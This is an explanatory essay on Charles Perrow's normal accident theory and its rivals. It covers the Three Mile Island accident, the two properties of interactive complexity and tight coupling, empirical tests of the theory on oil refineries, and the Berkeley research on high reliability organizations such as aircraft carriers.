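# Normal Accidents and Organizational Failure as a Third Root Cause of Catastrophe

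## Ignorance, incentives and a proposed third cause

Normal accident theory is the American sociologist Charles Perrow's account of why certain hazardous technologies, especially nuclear power plants, will eventually have serious accidents even if competent people run them carefully. Perrow developed it after the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The political scientist Scott Sagan later applied it to the safety of US nuclear weapons.

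Normal accident theory competes with two more familiar explanations of human-caused disasters. The first is ignorance, where the people in charge did not know the disaster could happen. The second is incentives, where they knew, or could easily have found out, but took the risk because they gained from it while others would bear the harm. Perrow proposes that the cause is sometimes structural and lies in how a system's parts affect one another and how quickly a disturbance spreads between them.

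### Two counterfactual tests

Both familiar explanations can be tested by asking what would have happened had things been different. Ignorance explains a disaster if giving the people in charge the knowledge they lacked would have prevented it, with the system, the staff and their rewards unchanged. That knowledge should include only what people could have learned beforehand with the time and methods available to them. Someone who knew the exact sequence of events in advance could stop nearly any accident, so without this limit the test couldn't separate ignorance from other causes.

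An accident at a chemical plant, which Perrow retells in *Normal Accidents* (1999 edition), is a good test of ignorance as an explanation. During start-up the operators had to lower the pressure of the fuel gas heating a reformer, a furnace in which gases react. Their procedure relied on the temperature of the gas leaving the reformer to follow the fuel pressure. Over part of the range it did not, because surplus fuel went through unburned and left the reading unchanged, so an operator watching the temperature could easily misjudge the adjustment. An engineer at the plant concluded that with the knowledge gained since, the failure "would not have occurred", which fits ignorance as the cause. But the engineer also expected the lesson to fade as staff moved on, and thought that a system needing "superhuman operators" to keep it within safe limits needed changing. A discussant of the engineer's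 paper added that crews struggled to control the older plants too. Ignorance, it seems, can explain a single accident without explaining the class of accidents it belongs to.

Incentives explain a disaster if, with everyone's knowledge unchanged, the decision-makers would have chosen differently and prevented it had they borne the full cost of the harm they risked. Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, set out the economics for the extreme case of human extinction in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). The marginal social benefit of effort to prevent a catastrophe, M, exceeds the marginal private benefit, MSB(M) > MPB(M), so private decision-makers do much less than society would want. A country that pays for safety shares the gain with every country that does not, and future people, who have most to lose, cannot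 vote, bargain or sue.

Perrow saw the same gap. He sorted the victims of accidents into operators, users such as passengers, bystanders, and future generations. An Ohio University *Book Review* of the 1984 edition notes that future generations get nothing from the risky activity and bear much of the burden. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act widened the gap for nuclear power by limiting what a utility would owe after an accident and leaving the taxpayer with the rest.

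The third claim is that some disasters would still happen even if people were well informed and also had every reason to be careful. Both conditions matter, because better knowledge alone might fail to prevent an accident if the owners ignored it, and full liability alone might fail if they didn't know what to fix. Ignorance and incentives can explain those accidents without a third cause. Perrow made the claim in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). He granted that better training, an overhauled regulator, the closing of plants near large cities and "a meaningful liability system" would all reduce other kinds of nuclear accidents. But he argued that normal accidents would remain, and would even increase with the complexity of the plant, including the complexity that safety features add.

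Three Mile Island is an imperfect example of a normal accident. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow describes the purest case as one without production pressure (pressure to deliver output, speed or savings at the expense of safety), in which no designer, manager or operator did anything seriously wrong. Yet he writes in the same entry that people at all levels of the company running Three Mile Island did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. What alarmed him was that an accident might eventually have happened even if they had. He may well be right, but he is extrapolating from what happened at Three Mile Island.

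### How Perrow reached the theory

Before 1979, Perrow studied who holds power inside organizations and how organizations use it in society. He was then asked to write a paper on Three Mile Island for the President's Commission investigating the accident. According to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, he had never thought about industrial accidents before. Investigators at the time routinely blamed faulty machines or operator error, and neither seemed like a subject for sociologists.

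"Something other than power was at work here, I quickly decided," Perrow recalled in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012). The recollection deserves some weight because a sociologist of power would naturally look first for a version of the incentive explanation, in which somebody's interests lie behind a disaster. Perrow looked at the structure of the plant instead and settled on two properties of it. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling is the lack of slack between parts, so that a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow's CV lists the commission paper as "TMI--A Normal Accident". The 1981 article followed, and then the 1984 book, *Normal Accidents*. According to its abstract, Perrow wrote the book after finding no coherent theory of accidents in either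 engineering or social science.

The word "normal" has long confused readers. Perrow meant that such accidents are inherent in the system, and he said explicitly that he did not mean they are common. He compared them to death, which is normal for people even though each person dies only once.

### Accidents, incidents and near misses

Perrow distinguishes accidents from incidents by how much of a system they disrupt. He divides a system into parts (a valve), units (a steam generator), subsystems (the steam generator together with the pumps and piping of its cooling circuit) and the system as a whole. An accident is an unintended event that does more than trivial damage to people or objects and disrupts at least a subsystem. If the disruption is limited to a part or a unit, the event is an incident.

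A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not. In 1971 a US B-52 bomber crashed in Michigan about two miles short of a nuclear power plant in its path. (Perrow's 1981 article gives the plane's distance from the plant as two seconds of flight, and his book gives it as twenty. At a B-52's speed, twenty must be right.) Whether an event is a near miss depends on which outcome is being considered. Three Mile Island was an accident, since much of the reactor core melted, but also a near miss for a large release of radioactivity.

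Among accidents proper, the theory's central distinction is between component failure accidents and system accidents, or normal accidents. In a component failure accident, one or more failures lead to harm "in an anticipated sequence". A system accident comes from "the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". The failures can be equally small in both kinds, and the difference is whether anyone had foreseen the path from failure to harm.

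*Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a report by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, treats the collision of two trains at Åsta in Norway as close to a component failure accident. One error was enough to cause it, and people in the railway knew that trains sometimes passed a signal at danger and what could follow on a single track without automatic train control. By contrast, the crew of the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, one of Perrow's examples, had no way of knowing that a slight jar to the hull had given the cargo oil a path to the engine room. Going up the Mississippi, the tanker had scraped a submerged wreck that some charts had misplaced. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, flowed along a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded.

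System accidents are hard to foresee partly because a plant's parts can combine in so many ways. Operators at Three Mile Island testified that the plant had one or two thousand valves. An analyst can work through a thousand valves one at a time, which is roughly how standard risk analysis works. Those thousand valves, however, form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, but nobody can check them all to find the ones that are not.

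System accidents are a small minority of accidents. When Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents*, US nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 reports of safety-related events a year. He estimated that 90 per cent were incidents, and that perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the remaining 300 or so accidents were system accidents. That makes 15 to 30 system accidents a year, based on his rough judgment of which accidents qualify.

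### What owners prefer to call an accident

In his 1981 article, Perrow sorted accidents differently, into unique, discrete, calculated-risk and normal accidents. He was as interested in who favours each label as in what it means.

Owners and managers most like to call an accident "unique", because that means no reasonable precaution would have helped and nobody is liable. Examples are a giant earthquake that brings down a building, or a pilot and co-pilot who have heart attacks at the same moment. Perrow thought owners and managers applied the label too broadly. If the bomber had hit the Michigan plant, it would have looked like a freak event, but pilots from the nearby air base routinely flew over the plant at 1,000 feet despite regular warnings not to.

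If an owner cannot call an accident "unique", the next best label is "discrete", meaning that one piece of equipment failed or one person made a mistake, and the rest of the system coped. This label brings some liability, but not much, because everybody accepts that things break. It is also reassuring, since the owner can fix the fault and carry on. Two months after the Three Mile Island accident, for example, Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, said that a single valve had failed and that the operators had then not followed the correct procedures. Perrow counted several equipment failures and a major design error, and noted that some experts had earlier recommended exactly what the operators did.

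In a calculated-risk accident, the owners knew an accident was possible and accepted the risk, as NASA reportedly did before the launch-pad fire that killed its astronauts. Owners avoid admitting that they calculated the risk because doing so would make liability easy to assign. Perrow conceded that the category is messy. In a sense people weigh every risk they know of, so the category would include almost every accident except those from unknown risks, which nobody can weigh.

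In Perrow's view, no owner wants an accident called "normal", because the owner would be admitting both liability and that disaster is inevitable at some unknown date. The point about liability is open to doubt. If nobody could have prevented the accident, nobody was negligent, and a defence lawyer might welcome that argument. Admitting inevitability is more damaging, since the owner usually plans to keep running the plant.

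The categories of accident correspond fairly well to the explanations. Discrete accidents mostly call for knowledge and repair, which fits ignorance, while calculated risks are what the incentive explanation describes and normal accidents correspond to the proposed third cause. Owners' preferences among these labels do not show that any particular accident was normal, but they are a reason to be wary of counting causes from official findings, because the parties who supply much of the evidence have an interest in how an accident is classified.

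### Three senses of "root cause"

Even two disinterested investigators can disagree about a cause and both be right, because they mean different things by the word. The President's Commission found that the major cause of the Three Mile Island accident was inappropriate action by the people operating and supervising the plant. The Essex Corporation, reporting to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traced the same errors to inadequate equipment design, information displays, emergency procedures and training.

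"Root cause" can mean a necessary condition, something without which the disaster would not have happened. Disasters in well-defended systems have many such conditions. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Richard Cook writes that each of the small failures behind a catastrophe is necessary and only the combination is sufficient. Showing that structure was a root cause in this sense is easy but does not establish much, because the stuck valve and the operators' decisions were also necessary.

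A more demanding meaning of "root cause" is a cause that is sufficient when the others are absent. The third claim needs this meaning, so complexity and tight coupling must be able to produce an accident without ignorance or bad incentives. Something still has to break, but Perrow takes ordinary breakages for granted because nothing people build is perfect. Sufficiency is hard to show. Perrow complained that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame A and B, and never visit the plants that had both and no accident. His own theory must also account for such plants, and he accepted that catastrophes, as opposed to accidents, require further conditions, such as the right wind or a population close by. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed thousands, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly.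 None were, because such conditions were missing.

People also use "root cause" for the most useful place to intervene, which need not be a cause in either of the other senses. A forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, compares the problem to an avalanche that many different people might set off, where changing the slope may work better than trying to stop every one of them. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) makes a similar argument against Perrow. Engineers can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink, and they can often replace a hazardous material or simplify a design without knowing which accident they have prevented. If so, an accident that nobody could have foreseen may still have been preventable, and the word "inevitable" is too strong.

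The three meanings can give different answers for one disaster. Twenty months after the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, the utility TEPCO admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, evaded regulations and trained its workers poorly. Perrow concluded that complexity and coupling had aided the disaster but not caused it, and said the same of Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and BP's spill in the Gulf of Mexico. So structure may have been a necessary condition at Fukushima, but it was not sufficient without the management failures. Structure may still have been a good place to intervene. Well before Fukushima, Perrow noted in an encyclopedia entry that there was no engineering need to put pools of spent fuel on top of nuclear plants. Conversely, the most practical remedy for a true system accident might be financial, if making owners pay for the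 risk led them to build something simpler.

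## Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow claims that a system's structure can cause an accident without ignorance or bad incentives. His claim depends on two properties he identified at Three Mile Island, interactive complexity and tight coupling. He expects system accidents only in systems that have both.

### The traits of complex and tightly coupled systems

Perrow calls an interaction linear if it belongs to the normal run of production or maintenance, or if operators can plainly see it even though nobody planned it. An interaction is complex if it is unfamiliar or unexpected and operators either cannot see it or cannot immediately understand it. Complexity in this sense has little to do with the number of parts, so a factory with thousands of machines can be linear. Even in the systems that worry Perrow, most interactions are linear. He suggests that a system prone to system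 accidents might have 90 per cent linear interactions, and a safer one 99 per cent.

Coupling concerns what people can do once something has gone wrong. In a loosely coupled system they can wait, change the order of the work or find a replacement for whatever has failed, while a tightly coupled system allows little of this.

Perrow's encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, sets out the traits of each property beside their opposites. These are the traits for complexity:

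| Complex systems | Linear systems |
|---|---|
| Parts close together | Parts spread out |
| Common-mode connections (one part serves several subsystems) | Dedicated connections |
| Interconnected subsystems | Segregated subsystems |
| Limited substitutions | Easy substitutions |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Multiple, interacting controls | Single-purpose, segregated controls |
| Indirect information | Direct information |
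| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding |

And these are the traits for coupling:

| Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|
| Delays in processing not possible | Delays possible |
| Fixed sequence of steps | Order of steps can change |
| Only one way to reach the goal | Alternative methods available |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment or staff | Slack possible |
| Buffers and backups only where designers put them | Buffers and backups also available by luck |
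| Substitutes only where designers planned for them | Substitutes also available by luck |

Many traits of complex systems come from a search for efficiency. A chemical plant, for example, may save fuel by using waste heat from one stage of production to warm another. If the heat exchanger between them fails, both stages go wrong at once, and the operators face two sets of symptoms mixed together. Equipment that is close together can also fail together, because one explosion may disable two pieces that have no working connection. In plants that transform materials instead of assembling them, information is often indirect and understanding is often limited. Nobody can look inside a chemical reaction as they could look at a half-built car, and engineers may know that a process works without fully knowing why.

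### Perrow's chart

Perrow plots industries and organizations on a chart, with interactions running from linear to complex and coupling from loose to tight. One example from each corner shows how the properties combine:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line | University |

A failure in the middle of an assembly line does not interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end. Workers can see where the trouble is, set the faulty pieces aside and carry on. A university has far more unplanned interactions, and Perrow notes that people there value them. But the university can find a substitute for an absent teacher or dean, delay or retract a mistaken decision, and let students take many courses in a different order.

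A dam is tightly coupled but not interactively complex. Once one component gives way, nobody can isolate the failure, and other components fail too. Engineers understand the sequence even when they cannot stop it. At a nuclear plant, a failure may spread just as fast, but along a path that nobody understands at the time.

Perrow argues that accidents in systems with only one of the properties are preventable in principle, though some, such as dam failures, can kill thousands of people. He reasons that people cannot improvise in a tightly coupled system, so they depend on the buffers and backups already installed, and designers can install these only against failures they have foreseen. In a linear system, designers can foresee nearly all failures. In a complex system they cannot, but if the coupling is loose, people have time to work out what has happened and improvise. When a system is both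 complex and tightly coupled, operators have only the installed defences against a failure that nobody foresaw.

### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island had two main water circuits. The primary circuit carried heat out of the reactor core under high pressure and passed it, through steam generators, to a secondary circuit, whose steam drove the turbine. Perrow counts four failures, all within the first thirteen seconds:

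1. The pumps in the secondary circuit stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from a seal in the equipment that purified the water and had set off a false signal. The turbine shut down, and the secondary circuit no longer carried heat away.
2. Emergency pumps started up to replace the lost flow, but they were pumping against two valves that workers had left closed after maintenance two days earlier. An operator checked that the pumps were running. A repair tag hung over one of the two lights that would have shown the valves closed, and eight minutes passed before anyone found the problem.
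3. Heat and pressure rose in the primary circuit. The reactor shut down automatically, which stopped the chain reaction but not the heat from radioactive decay. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, as it should have, and then stuck open.
4. A light in the control room indicated that the relief valve had closed. Engineers had added the light after an earlier failure of the valve, but it showed only that the signal to close had gone out, and not where the valve actually was.

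Three of the four failures had happened before, and operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. The reactor's design gave them little time to deal with all four. Its steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes. Perrow cites times of 15 or 30 minutes for other firms' designs.

Coolant escaped through the open valve for 140 minutes, and about 32,000 gallons were lost, a third of the total. As the pressure fell, water in the core began to boil. No instrument measured the water level in the core directly, so the operators had to judge it from other readings, mainly those from the pressurizer. The pressurizer is a tank, normally half full of water and half full of steam, that controls the pressure in the primary circuit and absorbs shocks. Steam forming in the core pushed water into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the reactor was losing water and pressure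 in the core was low. An official of Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's builder, later described the indicators' behavior as "a mysterious performance".

High-pressure injection pumps had meanwhile begun forcing cold water into the core. The operators cut the flow to about half because they had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely, known as "going solid". A full pressurizer has no cushion of steam, so a shock wave from a pump or valve could break the pipes. Some experts at Babcock & Wilcox, and at least one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had the same fear, although other engineers had already warned against cutting back in these circumstances. The right response depended on the kind of leak. A member of the President's Commission pointed out that operators had to decide about the injection before they could know which kind they had, and a Babcock & Wilcox engineer agreed.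 After the accident, the company issued new instructions that favoured keeping the pumps on. Several months later, operators at another plant followed them with dangerous results, and the instructions were revised to something closer to the old ones.

Other information came too late, or there was too much of it. So many alarms were sounding that the operators turned some off. The computer's printer jammed, and at one point its output was an hour and a half behind. Operators read one temperature as 230 degrees from a display, while the delayed printout gave 285, a reading that would have led them to act differently. One supervisor testified that each time they made a decision, "it was based on something we knew about". This illustrates interactive complexity, because the operators could reasonably explain most of the readings but still misunderstood the overall situation.

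Steam bubbles threatened to damage the main coolant pumps, so the operators had to shut those down too. The zirconium cladding around the fuel then reacted with the water and gave off hydrogen, which exploded in the containment building. The explosion raised the pressure to about half of what the building was designed to withstand. An operator said they had dismissed the pressure spike as "possibly instrument malfunction of some sort".

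*Accidents, Normal* says that someone who arrived about two hours into the accident saw what the others had missed, and that without that person the whole core could have melted. By Perrow's figure, over half of it did. Experts took years to learn that any fuel had melted, which was the accident's most important result. Perrow's 1981 article still describes the core as damaged and not melted, and the Department of Energy disclosed only in early 1985 that some of the fuel had melted, as the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* noted that year in its review of Perrow's book.

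It is less clear how much of the confusion came from the reactor itself and how much from its control room. A direct gauge of the water level, or a light that showed the relief valve's real position, would probably have made the accident much easier to understand. Perrow would reply that every such addition has side effects. One Babcock & Wilcox official was indeed reluctant to encourage a water-level gauge because it would make other problems worse. But it is hard to see why an improvement as modest as an accurate valve light would have made the plant more dangerous.

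### How rare combinations add up

Nuclear operators in 1979 trained only for accidents that the designers had anticipated, which generally had one major cause. Perrow thought this was unavoidable, because the number of possible accidents with several causes was "nearly limitless". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each of the roughly 166 million sets of three parts in a system of 1,000 has, on average, a one-in-a-billion chance per year of failing together in a harmful way. The system would then average about one such accident every six years, or six or seven over a working life of 40 years, even though an analyst who looked at any single set would rightly dismiss it.

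The result depends most on the one-in-a-billion chance, which is only an assumption. At one in a trillion, the same system would have an accident every 6,000 years. Ordinary failure rates do not obviously justify one in a billion. If every part independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given year, the chance that any three particular parts all failed that year would be one in a billion. But this calculation counts every coincidence as harmful, including failures months apart at opposite ends of the plant. If only one in a thousand sets of three parts could do any damage, each part would need a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing to give the same result.

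In a common-mode failure, a single cause disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Three safeguards that share a power supply or a careless maintenance crew may fail together far more often than multiplying their separate chances of failure would suggest.

The calculation also depends on any three parts being able to affect one another. If engineers divided the 1,000 parts into ten sections of 100 and trouble could not spread between sections, only 1,617,000 sets of three would remain. At the same rate for each set, the expected interval between accidents would grow from six years to about 600. The calculation also leaves out operators' ability to prevent accidents. If they had time to stop nine in ten harmful combinations, the original six-year interval would become 60 years.

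Complexity therefore affects the calculation mainly through the number of sets of failures that can interact, and coupling through the share that operators can catch. The calculation supports Perrow's claim that accidents are "inevitable" in a weak sense, since a system with any fixed chance of an accident above zero will have one if it runs for long enough. That could take six years or 6,000, depending on the engineering, and a wait of 6,000 years would be little reason to close a plant.

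### Central command and local discretion

Perrow thinks the two properties also require an organization to be run in opposite ways. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads quickly through steps that nobody can rearrange. Operators must respond at once in a prescribed way, and only the people at the top have a view of the whole system. This calls for central command. In a complex system, the people closest to the equipment are the ones who can notice that several small failures are combining in a way that no manual covers, so they need freedom to depart from procedure.

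An organization that runs a complex and tightly coupled system needs both centralized and decentralized control at once, which Perrow calls "difficult, and perhaps impossible". He found that risky systems usually erred towards centralization, and he thought this was because designers and managers preferred to keep power at the top. He also granted that immediate, centralized responses to failures had advantages.

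Three Mile Island offers evidence for both sides of the dilemma. The operators made matters worse by following their training, and a newcomer with a fresh view of the evidence helped save the rest of the core. But the injection pumps were working correctly until the operators used their discretion to cut them back, so someone who wanted stricter central control or more automation could cite the same accident. An organization might also centralize some decisions and leave others to operators, or change its arrangements in an emergency. Without evidence from organizations that have tried this, Perrow's argument supports no more than "perhaps impossible."

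### Decouple, simplify or abandon

Perrow saw no clear solution to the dilemma short of massive redesign and the resulting inefficiency. He proposed that society abandon systems that could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas, scale them back sharply, or redesign them with more linear interactions and looser coupling. In his 1984 book, he put nuclear power and nuclear weapons among the technologies to abandon.

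Some systems have already changed in the way Perrow wanted. Jet engines have simpler interactions than the piston engines they replaced. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once rules on separation and narrow routes were technically feasible. Dulac and colleagues describe how the system's designers also divided the airspace into sectors that do not interact, and carefully limited how controllers hand aircraft from one sector to the next. As a result, there is usually time to correct a controller's mistake.

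Perrow thinks many owners avoid redesign because of the expense and lost efficiency. He describes Canada's CANDU reactors as reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones, but far less efficient. The American industry had taken a compact design from the nuclear navy and scaled it up for economy. Babcock & Wilcox's reactor could keep running when the turbine stopped, which saved expensive downtime but made the plant depend heavily on the relief valve. After the accident, the company gave up that advantage and had the reactor shut down whenever the turbine did.

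Perrow thinks looser coupling can also do harm if it isolates plants so much that warnings from one do not reach the others.

Dulac and colleagues think that simpler, decoupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, so the choice is how much efficiency to give up for how much safety. Perrow comes close to conceding this in *Accidents, Normal*. He writes that almost all of the many systems that started out complex and tightly coupled have become more linear, more loosely coupled or both, and that nuclear plants may do so in time. If he is right, a tendency to normal accidents comes from particular designs and is not a permanent feature of a technology, which weakens the case for abandoning a technology and strengthens the case for redesigning it.

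Perrow argues that disasters have not forced more redesign because full catastrophes are hard to produce. A deadly gas leak requires a large volume of toxic material, the right wind, a population nearby, houses that let the gas in, residents with no warning and a poor emergency response from the plant. The explosion that destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough in England in 1974 happened on a Saturday, when few workers were in the plant and most of the townspeople were away shopping. In Florida, a vapour cloud that could have wiped out a suburb did not ignite because it was night and there were no cars nearby to provide a spark.

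The 17 American releases with Bhopal's potential fit this pattern, but they are less reassuring than they look. If each release had a one-in-ten chance of becoming a catastrophe, there would still be about a one-in-six chance that none of the 17 did. Perrow suspects that such runs of luck help explain why the people in charge keep building risky systems.

### Can anyone measure the two properties?

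Perrow placed systems on his chart by judgment, and critics have objected that others could place them differently. Robert Kates wrote in a 1986 review that without clear criteria for complexity and coupling, Perrow's examples seemed "anecdotal, inconsistent, and subjective". Andrew Hopkins argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that the theory's concepts are so ill-defined that it is unclear which accidents it covers, that it covers very few in any case, and that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects.

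The objection applies even to Perrow's simplest examples. He classes the assembly line as loosely coupled, but the Ohio University *Book Review* uses it to illustrate tight coupling, because workers must respond promptly to a breakdown or the line will produce a long series of defective products. The two properties also overlap. Limited substitution appears in both of Perrow's lists, and his 1981 article refers to parts that are "highly interactive, or 'tightly coupled'", as if the two were the same. Dulac and colleagues think that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity. A system can have one property without the other, as the dam shows, but in practice they may often occur together, which would make their separate effects hard to distinguish.

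Another difficulty is that whether an interaction is unexpected depends on who is judging it. Sammarco (2003), in *A Normal Accident Theory-Based Complexity Assessment Methodology for Safety-Related Embedded Computer Systems*, gives the example of a machine that a worker switches from automatic to manual to clear a jam. When the worker switches it back, the machine resumes what it was doing before the jam and injures the worker. The worker sees this as a system accident, but the designer sees it as the worker's error, because the machine did what it was supposed to do.

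In *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (2005), Sammarco tried to measure complexity as operators experience it. Thirty-two people carried out typical tasks on a simulated lighting control system, using a more complex and a less complex version, and rated how predictable, observable and usable it was. Sammarco compared the ratings with 15 measures of the system's internal structure, such as the number of independent paths through it. Five of the measures correlated with the ratings, and people found the more complex version less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. This suggests that engineers can measure at least part of what Perrow meant by complexity before they build a system. The study does not test his theory of accidents, because the volunteers were rating a lighting system and nothing dangerous could happen.

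Testing the theory requires accident records from many comparable systems. One plant's record is not enough because, as *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out, a normal accident remains possible however long a system has gone without one. But the theory would be in doubt if complex, tightly coupled plants had no more accidents than others. Frederick Wolf saw that oil refineries suited such a test because they resemble one another but differ in complexity and coupling. Wolf's *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) notes that very few people had tested the theory since 1984.

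Wolf's doctoral research, which Sammarco describes in detail, covered 36 refineries operating from 1992 to 1997. Wolf treated each refinery as a set of unit processes joined by pipes, with control points where operators monitor readings such as flow, pressure and temperature. The index of complexity was the number of different states that the refinery could be in:

C = the product of Qᵢⱼₖ over all i, j and k

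Here Qᵢⱼₖ is the number of possible states of reading k at control point j in process i. A hypothetical refinery with two processes, two control points in each and two readings at each point would have eight readings. If each could be low, normal or high, C would be 3⁸, or 6,561, and one more such reading would triple it. Wolf measured coupling more roughly, by the type of manufacturing process. Wolf classed continuous processes as tightly coupled, because they run in a fixed order with little slack, and semi-continuous and batch processes as less tightly coupled.

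Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous materials and more fires and explosions, as Perrow would expect. This is better evidence than a collection of striking cases because the sample includes refineries with few accidents. In a 2007 follow-up paper, Wolf and Patricia Sampson reported an interaction between complexity and coupling. That result gives Perrow more direct support, since he claims that the two together are worse than one would expect from their separate effects.

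Still, Wolf's measures only loosely match Perrow's concepts. The index counts possible states, whether or not operators can see and understand them, so a large refinery with familiar processes would score as highly complex. Large refineries also have more pipes and valves that can leak, so size could explain some of the pattern. Most releases and fires are probably component failure accidents, which are not the main focus of Perrow's theory. As Sammarco notes, the index is also specific to refineries, so researchers cannot use it to compare a refinery with an airline or a hospital.

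*Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) studied 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship (p = .01) between the resources available to a refinery and its accidental releases. Wolf concluded that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. A refinery with few spare staff or supplies has little slack, regardless of the process it uses.

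*Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, which also covers 70 refineries over those years, reports the same relationship after controlling for complexity and coupling, and another between resources and workers' injury rates. Surprisingly, capital spending on health, safety and the environment was not significantly related to either releases or injuries. A sample of 70 refineries could be too small to show a modest benefit, and refineries with poor records may spend more on safety because of them. But the result fits Perrow's suspicion that general slack protects a plant in ways that extra safety equipment may not.

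## Redundancy and high reliability organizations

High reliability theory is the view that well-run organizations can operate hazardous systems with almost no serious accidents. It comes from research that began in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley. Todd La Porte, a political scientist, Gene Rochlin, a physicist who had turned to the study of technology, and Karlene Roberts, a professor of organizational behaviour, wanted to know why some organizations that seemed bound to have disasters had not had them. Karl Weick, an organizational theorist then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. If the theory is right, good management can overcome interactive complexity and tight coupling, and a serious accident points to a badly run organization more than to an unmanageable design.

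*High reliability organizations* quotes Scott Sagan's summary of the central belief of high reliability theory, that "organizations, properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties". The theory therefore does not depend on finding unusually careful people.

### At sea with the Navy

The Berkeley group began by studying air traffic control, the electricity grid of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), and flight operations on two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, USS *Enterprise* and USS *Carl Vinson*. They later added PG&E's nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon. *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011) describes how they worked on the carriers. Over three years, three senior researchers went to sea for five to ten days at a time. One might work on the deck while another watched the bridge and a third learned from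 the tower how the crew launched and recovered aircraft.

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes aircraft carriers as the hardest of the original cases. A senior officer told the researchers to picture San Francisco Airport shrunk to one short runway that rocks from side to side, with planes taking off and landing at the same time. The crew, many of them about 20 years old, refuel aircraft with the engines running, among live bombs and rockets. Half the officers leave each year, and almost the whole crew changes about every 40 months. Much of what the crew need to know is not written down, and probably no one in the Navy is familiar with all of it.

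The best numbers in the study concern the arresting gear, the cables that stop a plane as it lands. For each landing, crews must set four engines to suit the plane's weight and speed. Too heavy a setting can pull the tailhook out of the plane, and too light a setting can let the plane roll off the deck into the sea. When the crews report the settings, two other stations repeat them, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening. In April 1987 the *Enterprise* recorded its 250,000th arrested landing, after about a million individual settings. There was no record of losing an aircraft to a setting error. Experienced crew members thought there had been six or seven serious errors across the fleet in 20 years. From this, Rochlin and colleagues estimated a rate of about one in a million, roughly the chance of a mid-air collision on a US domestic airline flight.

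This is an impressive record, but it covers only one task. Dulac and colleagues point out that carrier landings as a whole have a higher accident rate than many other high-risk activities. The fleet-wide estimate depends on people's memories, and the Navy did not document errors that were corrected in time, so nobody can tell how much of the success came from careful setting and how much from the checks. Even with no losses in 250,000 landings on the *Enterprise*, the true rate of such losses could be as high as one in about 83,000 (the 95 per cent upper bound).

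### Four features of reliable organizations

The Berkeley researchers credit four features, one of which is agreement that safety matters as much as performance. On the carriers, Rochlin and colleagues saw crews treat safety as a fixed limit and spend every spare moment before a deployment trying to become faster and more capable within that limit.

The crews also make many decisions locally. Anyone on the flight deck, including the lowest-ranking sailor, has a duty to halt flight operations if they see danger, without asking a superior. Someone who turns out to be wrong may face criticism but not punishment, and someone who was right often gets public congratulations. Officers plan the next day's flying by arguing with one another, in person and by phone, and a superior settles the matter only when they cannot. Yet the Navy remains a strict hierarchy, and Rochlin and colleagues think its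 stable ranks make the informal bargaining work. Roberts's *Advancing Organizational Reliability* describes a similar pattern across the group's cases. Decisions follow the hierarchy in routine times, but in an emergency they pass to whoever has the expertise, while managers watch and step in only if they see something about to go wrong.

Perrow argued that an organization can hardly be centralized and decentralized at once. Aircraft carrier crews are direct evidence against this, since they seem to manage both by switching between them as conditions change. They can do so because constant training has given them a shared idea of what to do when nobody is giving orders.

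The third feature is learning. Rochlin and colleagues compare the ship to "one gigantic school", in which everyone but the most junior people is teaching and training at the same time. They think even the high turnover helps, because newcomers question established practice and experienced petty officers have to defend it. A stable crew might grow complacent. Because they may not survive a serious error, the organizations also try to learn from simulations and from stories of other people's mistakes. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later reduced the approach to five maxims for managers: notice weak signals of trouble, resist simplification, stay close to operations, remain able to recover, and defer to expertise.

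Learning of this kind takes time and money. On one carrier, the Navy saved money by cutting two weeks from training before deployment. The crew had to finish training during a demanding mid-ocean exercise, and the researchers could see that the risks to people and equipment were higher.

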